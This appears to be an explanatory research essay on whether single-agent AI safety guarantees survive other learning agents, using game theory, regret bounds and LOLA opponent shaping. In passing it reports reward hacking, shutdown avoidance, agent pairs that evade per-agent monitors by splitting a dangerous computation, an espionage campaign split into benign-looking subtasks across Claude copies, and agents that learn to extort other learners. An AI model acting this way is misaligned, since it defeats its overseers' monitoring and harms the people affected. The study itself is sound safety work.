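# Do single-agent safety guarantees survive other learning agents? Impact measures, corrigibility, reward specification and safe exploration

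## The four safety formalisms and the single-agent setting they assume

Some AI safety researchers try to define safe behaviour mathematically, so that a designer can prove that an agent has a safety property instead of only testing for it. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal or a score. Four families of definitions cover much of this work. Impact measures limit how much an agent changes the world. Corrigibility concerns whether people can correct an agent or switch it off. Reward specification concerns whether the score an agent pursues matches what its designers want. Safe exploration is meant to keep an agent from causing accidents while it learns.

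Most of these definitions describe a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same. Many agents now work alongside other agents, some of which learn. A guarantee proved for the first setting may not hold in the second, and checking whether it does requires a precise description of both.

### One agent

The standard description of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions available to the agent. The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the agent a number at each step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

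A policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the expected return from taking a in s and then following a given policy. With the Q-values of the best policy, an agent could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents find good policies from experience. Q-learning, one of its best-known methods, estimates Q-values by trial and error.

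*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its research problems with a fictional robot that cleans an office. Suppose such a robot stands at a door, with a spill on the far side of the room. It gets a reward of 10 for wiping up the spill and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. A narrow passage leads to the spill in one step, but the robot will knock over a vase if it goes that way. The way round takes two steps and breaks nothing. The Q-value of the passage is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the Q-value of the way round is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A robot that maximises its return will therefore take the passage and break the vase, because doing so increases its return by 0.9.

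These figures hold only while P stays the same. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), an MDP's sets and functions must not change over time, and Q-learning was a method for stationary, single-agent environments.

### Several agents

A Markov game is the same model with more than one agent. Each agent i has its own action set and reward function Rᵢ, but the agents share one world, so the next state and every agent's reward depend on all their actions: P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) traces the idea to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work.

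Each agent's return now depends on the other agents' policies, so its best policy is defined only relative to theirs. The usual substitute for a single best policy is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The policies form an equilibrium if Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return, πᵢ is its policy, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all the other agents.

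Now suppose a courier robot works in the same office, with a parcel worth 10 to deliver and the same two routes. If both robots enter the passage, they get in each other's way and need three steps to come out, so each gets a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The returns are listed below, with the cleaner's first.

| | Courier takes the passage | Courier goes round |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaner takes the passage** | 7.29, 7.29 | 9, 8.1 |
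| **Cleaner goes round** | 8.1, 9 | 8.1, 8.1 |

In two equilibria, one robot takes the passage and the other goes round. In a third, each robot takes the passage at random about 53% of the time. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium two learning robots will reach. For the cleaner, the Q-value of the passage is 9 while the courier goes round and 7.29 once the courier switches to the passage. The cleaner's old estimate is then wrong, even though the building, the cleaner and its reward haven't changed. Researchers call this nonstationarity, meaning that the rules an agent faces change over time, here because another agent has changed its policy.

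### What each family offers, and to whom

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world, or what anyone can achieve in it, compared with a baseline. The baseline is an imagined course of events, usually the one in which the agent does nothing. Designers want such a penalty because nobody can list in advance everything the agent should avoid damaging. In the office, a penalty of 1 for the broken vase would lower the value of the passage from 9 to 8, so the robot would go around it. The penalty benefits bystanders, who have no part in the robot's task but have to live with what it does to the room.

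Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let its overseers correct it or switch it off. The cleaner earns nothing after someone turns it off, so if it simply maximises its return, it has a reason to keep away from the switch. Safe interruptibility is a narrower property, which requires that interruptions during training not change what the agent learns to value. If a supervisor keeps stopping the cleaner at the passage, the cleaner should not come to undervalue the passage or learn to work when the supervisor is out.

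Reward specification is the task of writing a reward function that an agent can maximise without defeating the designer's purpose. The typical failure is reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. The designer wants an assurance that a policy with a high score also performs well on the real goal. This is probably the hardest of the four to state as a theorem, because nobody has managed to write down the real goal.

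Safe exploration is about avoiding harm while an agent is still learning. The agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and some of them are dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A common formal version is the constrained MDP, in which expected cost, such as the rate of accidents, must stay below a limit. Some methods aim to respect the limit during training as well as at the end of it, which matters when people are near a robot that is still being trained.

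All these guarantees have much the same logical form. They assume one agent, with a policy or a method for learning one, and one transition rule P. Together these determine the probability of every course of events, and the guarantee is a claim about those probabilities. The do-nothing baseline of an impact measure is whatever P produces when the agent does nothing. Safe interruptibility compares what the agent learns about P with and without interruptions. A reward function is good or bad relative to the outcomes that P lets the agent reach. An accident rate measured in one period is informative about a later period only if P is the same in both. Corrigibility is a partial exception because some models of it include a human who can switch the agent off, but these models usually have only one human and one agent.

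Amodei and colleagues pointed out this problem early. They considered a very naive impact penalty, the distance between the present state and the initial state, and warned that an agent under it would resist every other source of change, including "the actions of any other agents". If another agent moves a vase to the windowsill, the robot has a reason to carry it back. They suggested instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy, so that the robot isn't penalized for changes other agents make. This works if we assume the other agents would have done the same things whether or not the robot acted. They also noted that side effects are only a stand-in for what people really care about, which is harm to the interests of others, and that avoiding such harm would require understanding the other agents.

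### From safe agents to safe groups

Several authors have argued that a group of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) devotes a section to this claim. It uses game theory to argue that when each agent makes the best choice for its own goals, all of them can end up worse off, as in an arms race or the depletion of a shared resource. It concludes that single-agent safety is insufficient and that safety among many agents will take deliberate effort.

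In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) had earlier called multi-agent failures more complex and less well understood than single-agent ones. In one of Manheim's models, each agent increases its own quantity without seeing the others'. The shared result equals the total up to a threshold, and the negative of the total beyond it. With five fishing fleets and a threshold of 100 tonnes, catches of 20 tonnes each give a result of +100, but catches of 21 tonnes each give −105. No fleet comes near the threshold alone, so an inspector who looked at only one would find nothing wrong. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent damages its own outcome because of what others do, so the model applies to safety only where the damage also falls on people.

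*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested single language models and teams of nine copies (a project manager and eight programmers) on building software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so capability alone does not predict the result. The paper attributes much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, because programmers kept to their own modules and did not check the whole program. The gap closed when teams had a written safety specification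 and one member with the authority to fix anything.

That is a large effect, but it does not quite establish the general claim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but concedes that none of the studies it cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The group may fail because groups behave differently from individuals, or it may magnify a small fault that each member already had.

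A proof can separate the two explanations. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, call an agent unsafe if it ever asks a computer to run a program from some dangerous class. In one construction, the first agent only sends a number, k, to a second agent, which runs a dangerous program if it receives k and otherwise stops at once. Each agent is safe on every input when run alone, but together they are unsafe. One might object that the second agent was never safe in any useful sense, since a tester who sent it enough messages would have found the trigger. Another of their constructions avoids this objection by making the dangerous program a chain of two harmless ones. One agent runs the first and passes its output to the other, which runs the second. Neither agent ever requests a dangerous program under any circumstances, so even a perfect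 monitor on each would block nothing, yet the pair computes the dangerous result.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a similar real case. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Anthropic's model Claude split an espionage campaign into subtasks that looked benign, then gave them to separate copies of Claude to carry out. The proof and this incident show that safety does not always carry over from the members to the group, but some safety properties may still do so. Neither concerns the particular guarantees of the four families.

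### Other agents as part of the environment

A respectable opposing view holds that nothing new is needed, because an environment is whatever lies outside the agent, and that includes other agents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) states that once the policies of all the other agents are given, the remaining agent can treat them as "part of the environment", which reduces its problem to a single-agent one with partial observation. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does the same in a more general setting. It combines the shared environment and the other agents' policies into a "subjective environment" for each agent, and stresses that the result is an ordinary environment to which the ordinary theory applies.

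The mathematics is sound. If the courier takes the passage on a random quarter of its trips, the cleaner faces a passage that is blocked a quarter of the time, with a Q-value of 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 7.29, or about 8.57. The cleaner's problem is the same whether a courier or a sticking door blocks the passage, and any theorem about MDPs applies. But the construction takes the other agents' policies as given. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same construction and notes that each agent's personal environment depends on the policies of the others, so it changes when they learn. A cleaner that doesn't distinguish the courier from the door also misses the chance to influence the courier. Akbir, in *Why multi-agent safety is important*, compares a child who gets wet in the rain, which nobody can change, with one who gets wet from the water gun of another child, who can be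 talked to.

Another way to keep the single-agent theory is to treat the whole group as one agent and prove properties of the group. Franco and Gershenson point out that their earlier results then apply directly. But certificates for the individual members no longer help, and the number of situations to check grows exponentially with the number of agents. Someone must also be able to inspect all the agents, which is unlikely when they belong to different firms.

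Both sides have a point, and which is right in a given case depends on what the other agents do. Most of the theory still holds if another agent's policy never changes. It may not hold if that policy drifts independently, if the other agent responds to the first, or if it acts to influence what the first agent learns. The answer also depends on the guarantee, because an impact penalty and an accident limit use the fixed transition rule in different places. It is therefore more useful to examine one formalism and one kind of other agent at a time. A guarantee survives if its proof still works unchanged. It needs repair if the proof works only with a specific extra assumption or change to the method, and the answer should then include the drawbacks of that repair. A guarantee breaks if there is a counterexample.

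These verdicts apply most directly to agents that fit the definitions. Anwar and colleagues doubt how far results from multi-agent reinforcement learning carry over to agents built on language models, which have no explicitly represented reward function and learn mostly from human text. A proof that still holds for the cleaner and the courier is therefore weaker evidence about two chatbots with access to the same codebase. A counterexample probably generalizes better, since if a method fails for two simple robots in a corridor, there is no obvious reason to expect it to work for anything more complicated.

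## How to state a guarantee and model the other learners

Authors who prove a guarantee for a single agent usually introduce the environment once, at the start, and then take it for granted. Checking the guarantee among other learners means bringing the environment back into the statement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the guarantee out in full, with every "for all" and "there exists" in its place.
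2. List what the proof assumes about the environment.
3. Choose a grade of other agent: fixed, drifting, responsive or shaping.
4. Look for a proof that still works with that agent present, or for a counterexample.

Q-learning's convergence theorem makes a good test case, because some impact measures and some results about interruption depend on learned Q-values. After each step, the agent corrects its estimate by the rule

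Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward it has just received and the step size α is the share of the error that it corrects. In full, the theorem is this: for every MDP with finitely many states and actions, and every starting table of estimates, if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate, then with probability 1 the estimates converge to the Q-values of the best policy. The premise at risk is easy to miss. It sits in the words "for every MDP", which settle on one transition rule and one reward function before the first step.

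Whether the theorem is true depends on where the other agent's policy enters this sentence. "For every policy of the other agent, the estimates converge" is true, because that policy and the world together make up one MDP. "For every sequence of policies, one for each step, the estimates converge" is false, and it remains false if the other agent may choose each policy after seeing what the learner has done. Researchers call any other agent an "opponent", friendly or not. An opponent is oblivious if it settles its sequence of policies before play begins, and adaptive if its policies can depend on the learner's behaviour.

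### The transition rule one agent sees

Suppose agent i picks action aᵢ in state s. At the same moment, and without seeing aᵢ, the others pick a₋ᵢ with probability πₜ(a₋ᵢ | s). Each combination of actions leads to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ). Agent i controls only its own action, so the transition rule it faces is the average over everyone else's:

Pₜ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ πₜ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ.

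The P on the right has no t, but πₜ does. Subtracting one step from the next gives

Pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, aᵢ) − Pₜ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ [πₜ₊₁(a₋ᵢ | s) − πₜ(a₋ᵢ | s)] P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

So the rule changes when the others' policies change, unless their actions don't affect what happens next or the effects of the changes cancel out. The same holds for the reward. If the courier goes from using the passage on 25% of its trips to 60%, the cleaner's chance of getting through in one step falls from 0.75 to 0.4. An agent that records the others' actions as well as its own can estimate the unaveraged P, which stays fixed, but it still has to predict what they will do.

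Learners that adapt to each other may never settle on fixed policies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis et al., 2019) gives the example of two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. If one starts to favour paper, the other learns to play scissors, which leads the first to learn rock, and so on.

An agent's estimate can stay wrong for several attempts after its partner changes. Suppose an agent gets 1 if its partner cooperates on a joint task and 0 otherwise, or can work alone for a sure 0.5. The partner has been cooperating 90% of the time, so the agent values the joint task at 0.9. Its step size is 0.1, and each task is a separate episode, so there is no future reward to count. The partner's rate of cooperation then drops to 10%. On average, each further attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0.1, so after n attempts it is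 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ. This is still 0.53 after six attempts and falls to 0.48 after the seventh, when the agent switches to working alone. Each of those seven attempts was worth 0.4 less on average than working alone, a total loss of 2.8. If the partner later goes back to 90%, an agent that always takes the option with the higher estimate will not find out, because it no longer attempts the joint task.

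Shrinking step sizes, which the convergence theorem requires, make this worse. After 1,000 attempts at 90%, an agent that averages all its experience needs another 1,000 at 10% before its estimate falls to 0.5. A partner can also prevent convergence by alternating between 90% and 10% in blocks, each ten times as long as the one before. Even if the agent keeps trying the joint task, its average swings between about 0.83 and 0.17 forever. This partner does not respond to the agent, so the convergence guarantee already fails for drifting agents.

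One repair is to keep the step size constant and assume that the partner changes slowly. If the partner's rate of cooperation moves by at most 0.001 per step, the estimate of an agent with a step size of 0.1 lags by at most about 0.01 in the long run. But the estimate never settles. When the partner cooperates about half the time, random variation alone gives it a standard deviation of about 0.11. A step size of 0.01 cuts that to about 0.035 but raises the maximum lag to about 0.1. The repaired guarantee is only that the estimate stays near the partner's changing rate of cooperation, and it depends on a limit on how fast the partner changes, which the designer may not control.

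### Four grades of other agent

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* describes another agent by its policy-generating function, which takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns its current policy. The four grades differ in what that function depends on.

| Grade | What changes its policy | Example in the office | Survey methods closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | Nothing | The courier takes the passage on a quarter of its trips, always | Ignore |
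| **Drifting** | Time, or events unrelated to the learner | The courier's owner revises its timetable every month | Forget; respond to target models; learn models |
| **Responsive** | What the learner does | The courier avoids the passage after meeting the cleaner there | Forget, if the response is slow; theory of mind |
| **Shaping** | What it wants the learner to learn | The courier blocks the passage for a week so that the cleaner gives it up | Theory of mind |

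The survey illustrates its methods with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A learner that ignores changes in its partner's behavior can find the best reply to a partner who cooperates at random a quarter of the time. Its policy stops being optimal if the partner switches to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

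Methods that forget give recent experience more weight. One of them, WoLF-PHC, converges to a stable policy when both players use it, but has no such guarantee against other opponents. Methods that respond to target models prepare for a known list of opponents and do badly against strategies outside it. Methods that learn models need no list, but they assume that opponents change infrequently, and they don't account for opponents that reason about the learner. Theory-of-mind methods do account for such opponents, and compute a best reply to the other agent's best reply. However, someone has to specify the simplest strategies in advance, and the calculation can take a lot of computing power.

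The methods correspond only loosely to the grades, because the survey classifies the learner and the grades classify the other agent. Minimax-Q, for example, belongs to the target category but assumes an opponent that tries to minimise the learner's reward. It therefore offers some protection against all four grades, but it makes the learner cautious. The survey also sorts opponents by speed, into those that do not adapt, adapt slowly or change abruptly. Speed matters for repairs, as the example of the partner with the speed limit showed. The grades are based on causes because the cause determines where the other agent's policy belongs in the guarantee.

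A proof that allows any response also covers drifting and fixed agents, and a counterexample with a drifting agent also refutes the claim for responsive ones. Formally, a shaping agent is a responsive agent with a purpose, so the same proof would cover it. It deserves its own grade because many proofs hold only for typical or well-behaved responses, and a shaping agent has a reason to look for the exceptions. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that an agent could learn to extort another that adapted to it during a game.

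### Putting the other agents' memory into the state

Tit-for-tat is a borderline case because its rule never changes, but its next move depends on what the learner has just done. If the state includes the previous round, tit-for-tat is fixed and the single-agent theory applies. Otherwise, it is responsive.

A defender of that theory can do the same with any learner. Let m be everything the other agent remembers, such as its table of Q-values or the weights of its neural network, and let U be the rule by which it updates m. The combined state (s, m) then follows the rule

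P(s′, m′ | s, m, aᵢ) = Σ π(a₋ᵢ | s, m) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) U(m′ | m, s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′), summed over a₋ᵢ.

The right-hand side does not depend on t, so the rules are fixed again. This is the strongest defense of the single-agent view, because it no longer takes the other agents' policies as given. Every learning program, including one designed to shape other learners, has such an update rule. If people rewrite the program from outside, the defender can include those people in the state too. The combined state has correct Q-values and a best policy. Against tit-for-tat, this approach also works in practice, because the previous round has only four possible outcomes.

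Most learners remember far more. A courier that stores 20 numbers with 100 possible values each has 10⁴⁰ possible memories. The convergence theorem requires the cleaner to meet each of them infinitely often, but it will never meet most of them even once. The cleaner also can't see the courier's memory, or reset it to an earlier value to try something different. And if the courier models the cleaner, its memory includes that model, which may in turn contain a model of the courier. Each of these obstacles has its own literature.

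### Learning when the other agent's memory is hidden

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of learning by regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned. Over K episodes,

Regret(K) = max_μ Σ [V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)], summed over the episodes k,

where μₖ is the agent's policy in episode k, νₖ is the opponent's, and V is the agent's expected return. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks to nothing. If it grows in proportion to K, the agent never catches up. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, use the example of an opponent who plays rock in the first half of a long match and paper in the second. Over 1,000 games, always playing paper wins 500 and draws 500. A player who chooses at random, as the Nash equilibrium prescribes, breaks even on average and has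 a regret of 500.

Low regret can be impossible to achieve even against an opponent that does not react to the learner. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* for agents that cannot see the opponent's actions. Their construction resembles a combination lock. The agent makes H choices between two actions and gets the high reward only if all of them are right. The combination stays the same, but the opponent randomly scrambles the intermediate states in every episode, so the agent cannot use them to tell whether its choices so far are right. It can only try whole combinations, of which there are 2ᴴ. Regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, until K is on the order of 2ᴴ, which is over a million for 20 choices.

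The difficulty remains even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin proved a similar exponential bound for a game of constant size in which the opponent follows a fixed rule that depends on the whole history. In their proof, the opponent's action determines the next state at every second step. By basing that action on the history, the opponent can imitate any single-agent problem with hidden states, and some of those are known to take exponentially many episodes to learn. This largely answers the reply from the combined state, because rules that are fixed but partly hidden can still be that hard to learn.

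If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, Liu and colleagues can reduce regret to the order of √K against the best policy that depends only on the current state. This disclosure is plausible when one firm runs all the agents, but much less so when competitors run them. Liu and colleagues also proved that achieving low regret is computationally hard even when the opponent reveals its policies, the game is known and the opponent chooses from a small known set of policies.

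Knowing how the other agent learns may not be enough either. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) considers a learner that uses Hedge, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions that have worked well. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient program can compute a near-optimal strategy against this learner in general, even when it learns very slowly. The problem becomes easy if the learning rate is zero, which makes the learner a fixed agent. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives a hardness proof for mean-based learners, which favour whatever has done best on average. These results also limit what a shaping agent can compute in the worst case, though it can do damage without a near-optimal plan.

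### Learning when nobody can start again

The regret formula is flawed when the other agent responds, because it compares the agent with a policy that faces the same νₖ, even though a different policy might have provoked different behaviour. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 a round, yet by the formula their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because defecting against the recorded moves would have earned more. In reality, a player who always defected would soon have earned only 0.2 a round. Policy regret corrects this by taking into account how the other agent would have responded to the alternative policy. A guarantee of low ordinary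 regret can therefore hold against a responsive agent but mean little.

Policy regret is the better measure, but it can be impossible to keep low. Suppose the courier decides after the cleaner's first trip whether to leave the passage free or be in the way on every later trip. One type of courier leaves it free only if the cleaner used the passage on that first trip, and another only if the cleaner went round. The cleaner can't tell the types apart beforehand, so whatever it does first, one of them will leave it with 8.1 a trip instead of 9. With that type, it loses about 900 over 1,000 trips, whatever it learns later. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that an opponent with unlimited memory can force losses that grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Their benchmark, the best single policy repeated in every episode, is less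 demanding than the one in this example.

Their positive result requires three assumptions: the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent policies, its rule for responding doesn't change, and it responds similarly to similar policies. Policy regret then grows only as the square root of the number of episodes. Without the third assumption, regret can depend on the number of policies the learner might use, which is 2¹⁵ = 32,768 for a tiny problem with two actions, three steps and five states. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues have an algorithm for opponents that change their strategies slowly. All these assumptions are about somebody else's agent, and a shaping agent could violate them on purpose.

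A related obstacle appears in assistance games, where a person knows the goal and a machine has to infer it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that if an adversary can choose the person's preferences in response to past play, some games in which the person has two actions force a regret of at least T/6 over T rounds. The paper's algorithms therefore assume an oblivious adversary, whose choices don't depend on past play.

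A designer can also aim for a lower target, such as the game's minimax value, which is the most an agent can secure against an opponent that does its worst. For the cleaner it is 8.1, since going round earns that much whatever the courier does. Tian and colleagues have an algorithm whose total shortfall from this value over K episodes grows only like K^(2/3), without seeing the opponent's actions. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) refines the benchmark and also gives a bound for adaptive opponents. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) then showed that the earlier paper's algorithm, run with a fixed setting, can still lose on the order of K^(2/3) against an opponent that changes its policy at most once, and improved the rate to about √K. Ignoring constants, this reduces the loss over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000.

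For safety, a guaranteed floor may be a better target, since most people would accept a slower cleaner if its performance never fell below a known level. But a lower floor is less useful, and if there were no way round the passage, the worst courier could hold the cleaner to 7.29.

### Agents that predict each other

Suppose the cleaner and the courier each try to predict the other. In the standard Bayesian method, each starts with a list of strategies the other might follow, assigns them probabilities, updates these as it watches, and plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, provided that each gave positive probability to what the others actually do. That probability is the "grain of truth". But the others are also playing best replies to their own beliefs,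 so the list must contain the best replies to beliefs about the strategies on it. Finding a large list with this property is the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a small list of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each one cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, its best reply is also on the list. This is no longer true if tit-for-tat is added. After a defection, a player might then do best to cooperate again in case the other is playing tit-for-tat and will follow, but no strategy on the list is the first to return to cooperation.

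Several impossibility theorems suggested that no rich list could work. One concerns matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A rational player chooses at random only when both sides have exactly the same value. If the payoffs are altered by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, so the players stop randomising. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them passes up an easy win.

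The 2016 solution relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that all the agents can consult. The oracle correctly answers whether a program will output 1 with a probability above p, except that it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. This exception prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could use the oracle to check which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle then answers at random with equal odds, so each output has a probability of one half and there is no contradiction. With such an oracle, the list can include every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the list.

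In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same device for agents that also predict their own actions.

So agents that contain models of each other are logically possible, despite what the impossibility theorems had led people to expect. The practical value of this result is doubtful. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle, except perhaps for agents with a common culture or for parts of a single mind. And the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium. With the small list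 for the prisoner's dilemma, both players can end up defecting forever.

Agents that don't know what game they are in may also explore too little to find a better policy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example with matching pennies, in which one player repeats the same three moves and wins two-thirds of the time, while the other always shows the same side. The loser could do better, but it will never try if its initial beliefs make any change of policy look likely to end in zero reward forever. The paper proposes Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

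This remedy is troubling for safety because the exploration includes actions that a cautious agent would avoid for good reason. The definition of success leaves out the damage from those actions, since it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from its present situation. If a cleaning robot short-circuits itself by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, it still counts as optimal if it then does as well as possible in that condition.

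## Learners that influence what other learners learn

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions, or its own updates, for their effect on what another agent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the first algorithm designed to do this.

### The LOLA update

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, such as neural network weights, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the agents' expected returns. The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change to θ₁ raises V₁ fastest. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and takes a small step in that direction: θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size.

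LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner and takes its next step into account:

1. Predict the step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the other agent's step size.
2. Aim for a high return after that step instead of before it: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂).
3. For a small step, approximate this by V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η(∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁).
4. Differentiate with respect to θ₁, remembering that the predicted step also depends on θ₁.

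The result is

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)(∇₁∇₂V₂).

The first part is the naive learner's gradient, and the rest is the shaping term, in which ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in θ₁ redirects agent 2's learning. If either is zero, agent 1 gains nothing from shaping. The last step also produces the term η(∇₂V₂)(∇₁∇₂V₁), which Foerster and colleagues left out to focus on the influence over the other agent's learning. This term is zero once agent 2's parameters have stopped changing.

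Suppose the cleaner can clear shelf space for the courier, and the courier can put its boxes on the shelves instead of the floor. Let θ₁ be the amount of space cleared and θ₂ the amount of it that the courier uses, with returns

V₁ = θ₂ − θ₁²/2 and V₂ = θ₁θ₂ − θ₂²/2.

The cleaner benefits from a clear floor, but its work on the shelves lowers its return. The courier does best by matching whatever space it finds, because ∇₂V₂ = θ₁ − θ₂ is zero when θ₂ = θ₁.

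A naive cleaner follows ∇₁V₁ = −θ₁, which reflects only the effort of clearing shelves, so it stops clearing them. The courier matches it, and both end with 0. For a LOLA cleaner, ∇₂V₁ and ∇₁∇₂V₂ both equal 1, so the shaping term equals η. If η is 0.1, the full gradient is −θ₁ + 0.1 and the cleaner settles at θ₁ = 0.1. The courier matches it, and the cleaner earns 0.1 − 0.1²/2 = 0.095.

The cleaner could earn much more by committing to some θ₁ and waiting for the courier to match it. Its return would then be θ₁ − θ₁²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when θ₁ = 1. LOLA earns less because it accounts for only the courier's next step, which covers a tenth of the distance to the new match. If it accounted for ten steps, the same calculation would give θ₁ = 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and a return of about 0.44.

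The courier's return also rises, from 0 to 0.005 under LOLA and to 0.5 under full commitment. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the shaping term depends on how the other agent learns and not on how high its return is. If the courier had kept its tools on those shelves, its return would be lower by θ₁. Its gradient with respect to θ₂ would be the same, so both agents would learn exactly what they learned before, but the courier would end with −0.095 under LOLA or −0.5 under full commitment.

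Predicting the other agent is not enough to shape it. Papoudakis and colleagues describe an earlier method that also predicts the opponent's next step but treats that step as a constant. In the shelf example, a cleaner using this method would still settle at 0, because it ignores its own influence on that step.

### From tit-for-tat to extortion

LOLA's best-known results come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player scores −1 a round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 0 and its partner −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98 a round, which means almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and 81% of the time they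 had learned tit-for-tat. A LOLA learner paired with a naive one scored −1.28 and its partner −1.54, so both did better than two naive learners.

A second version of LOLA, which anticipated the first version's updates, did no better, earning −1.17 compared with the first version's −1.14. Foerster and colleagues were encouraged because this suggested that shaping need not lead to an arms race. But they warned that an opponent using a broader search than gradient steps might still exploit LOLA.

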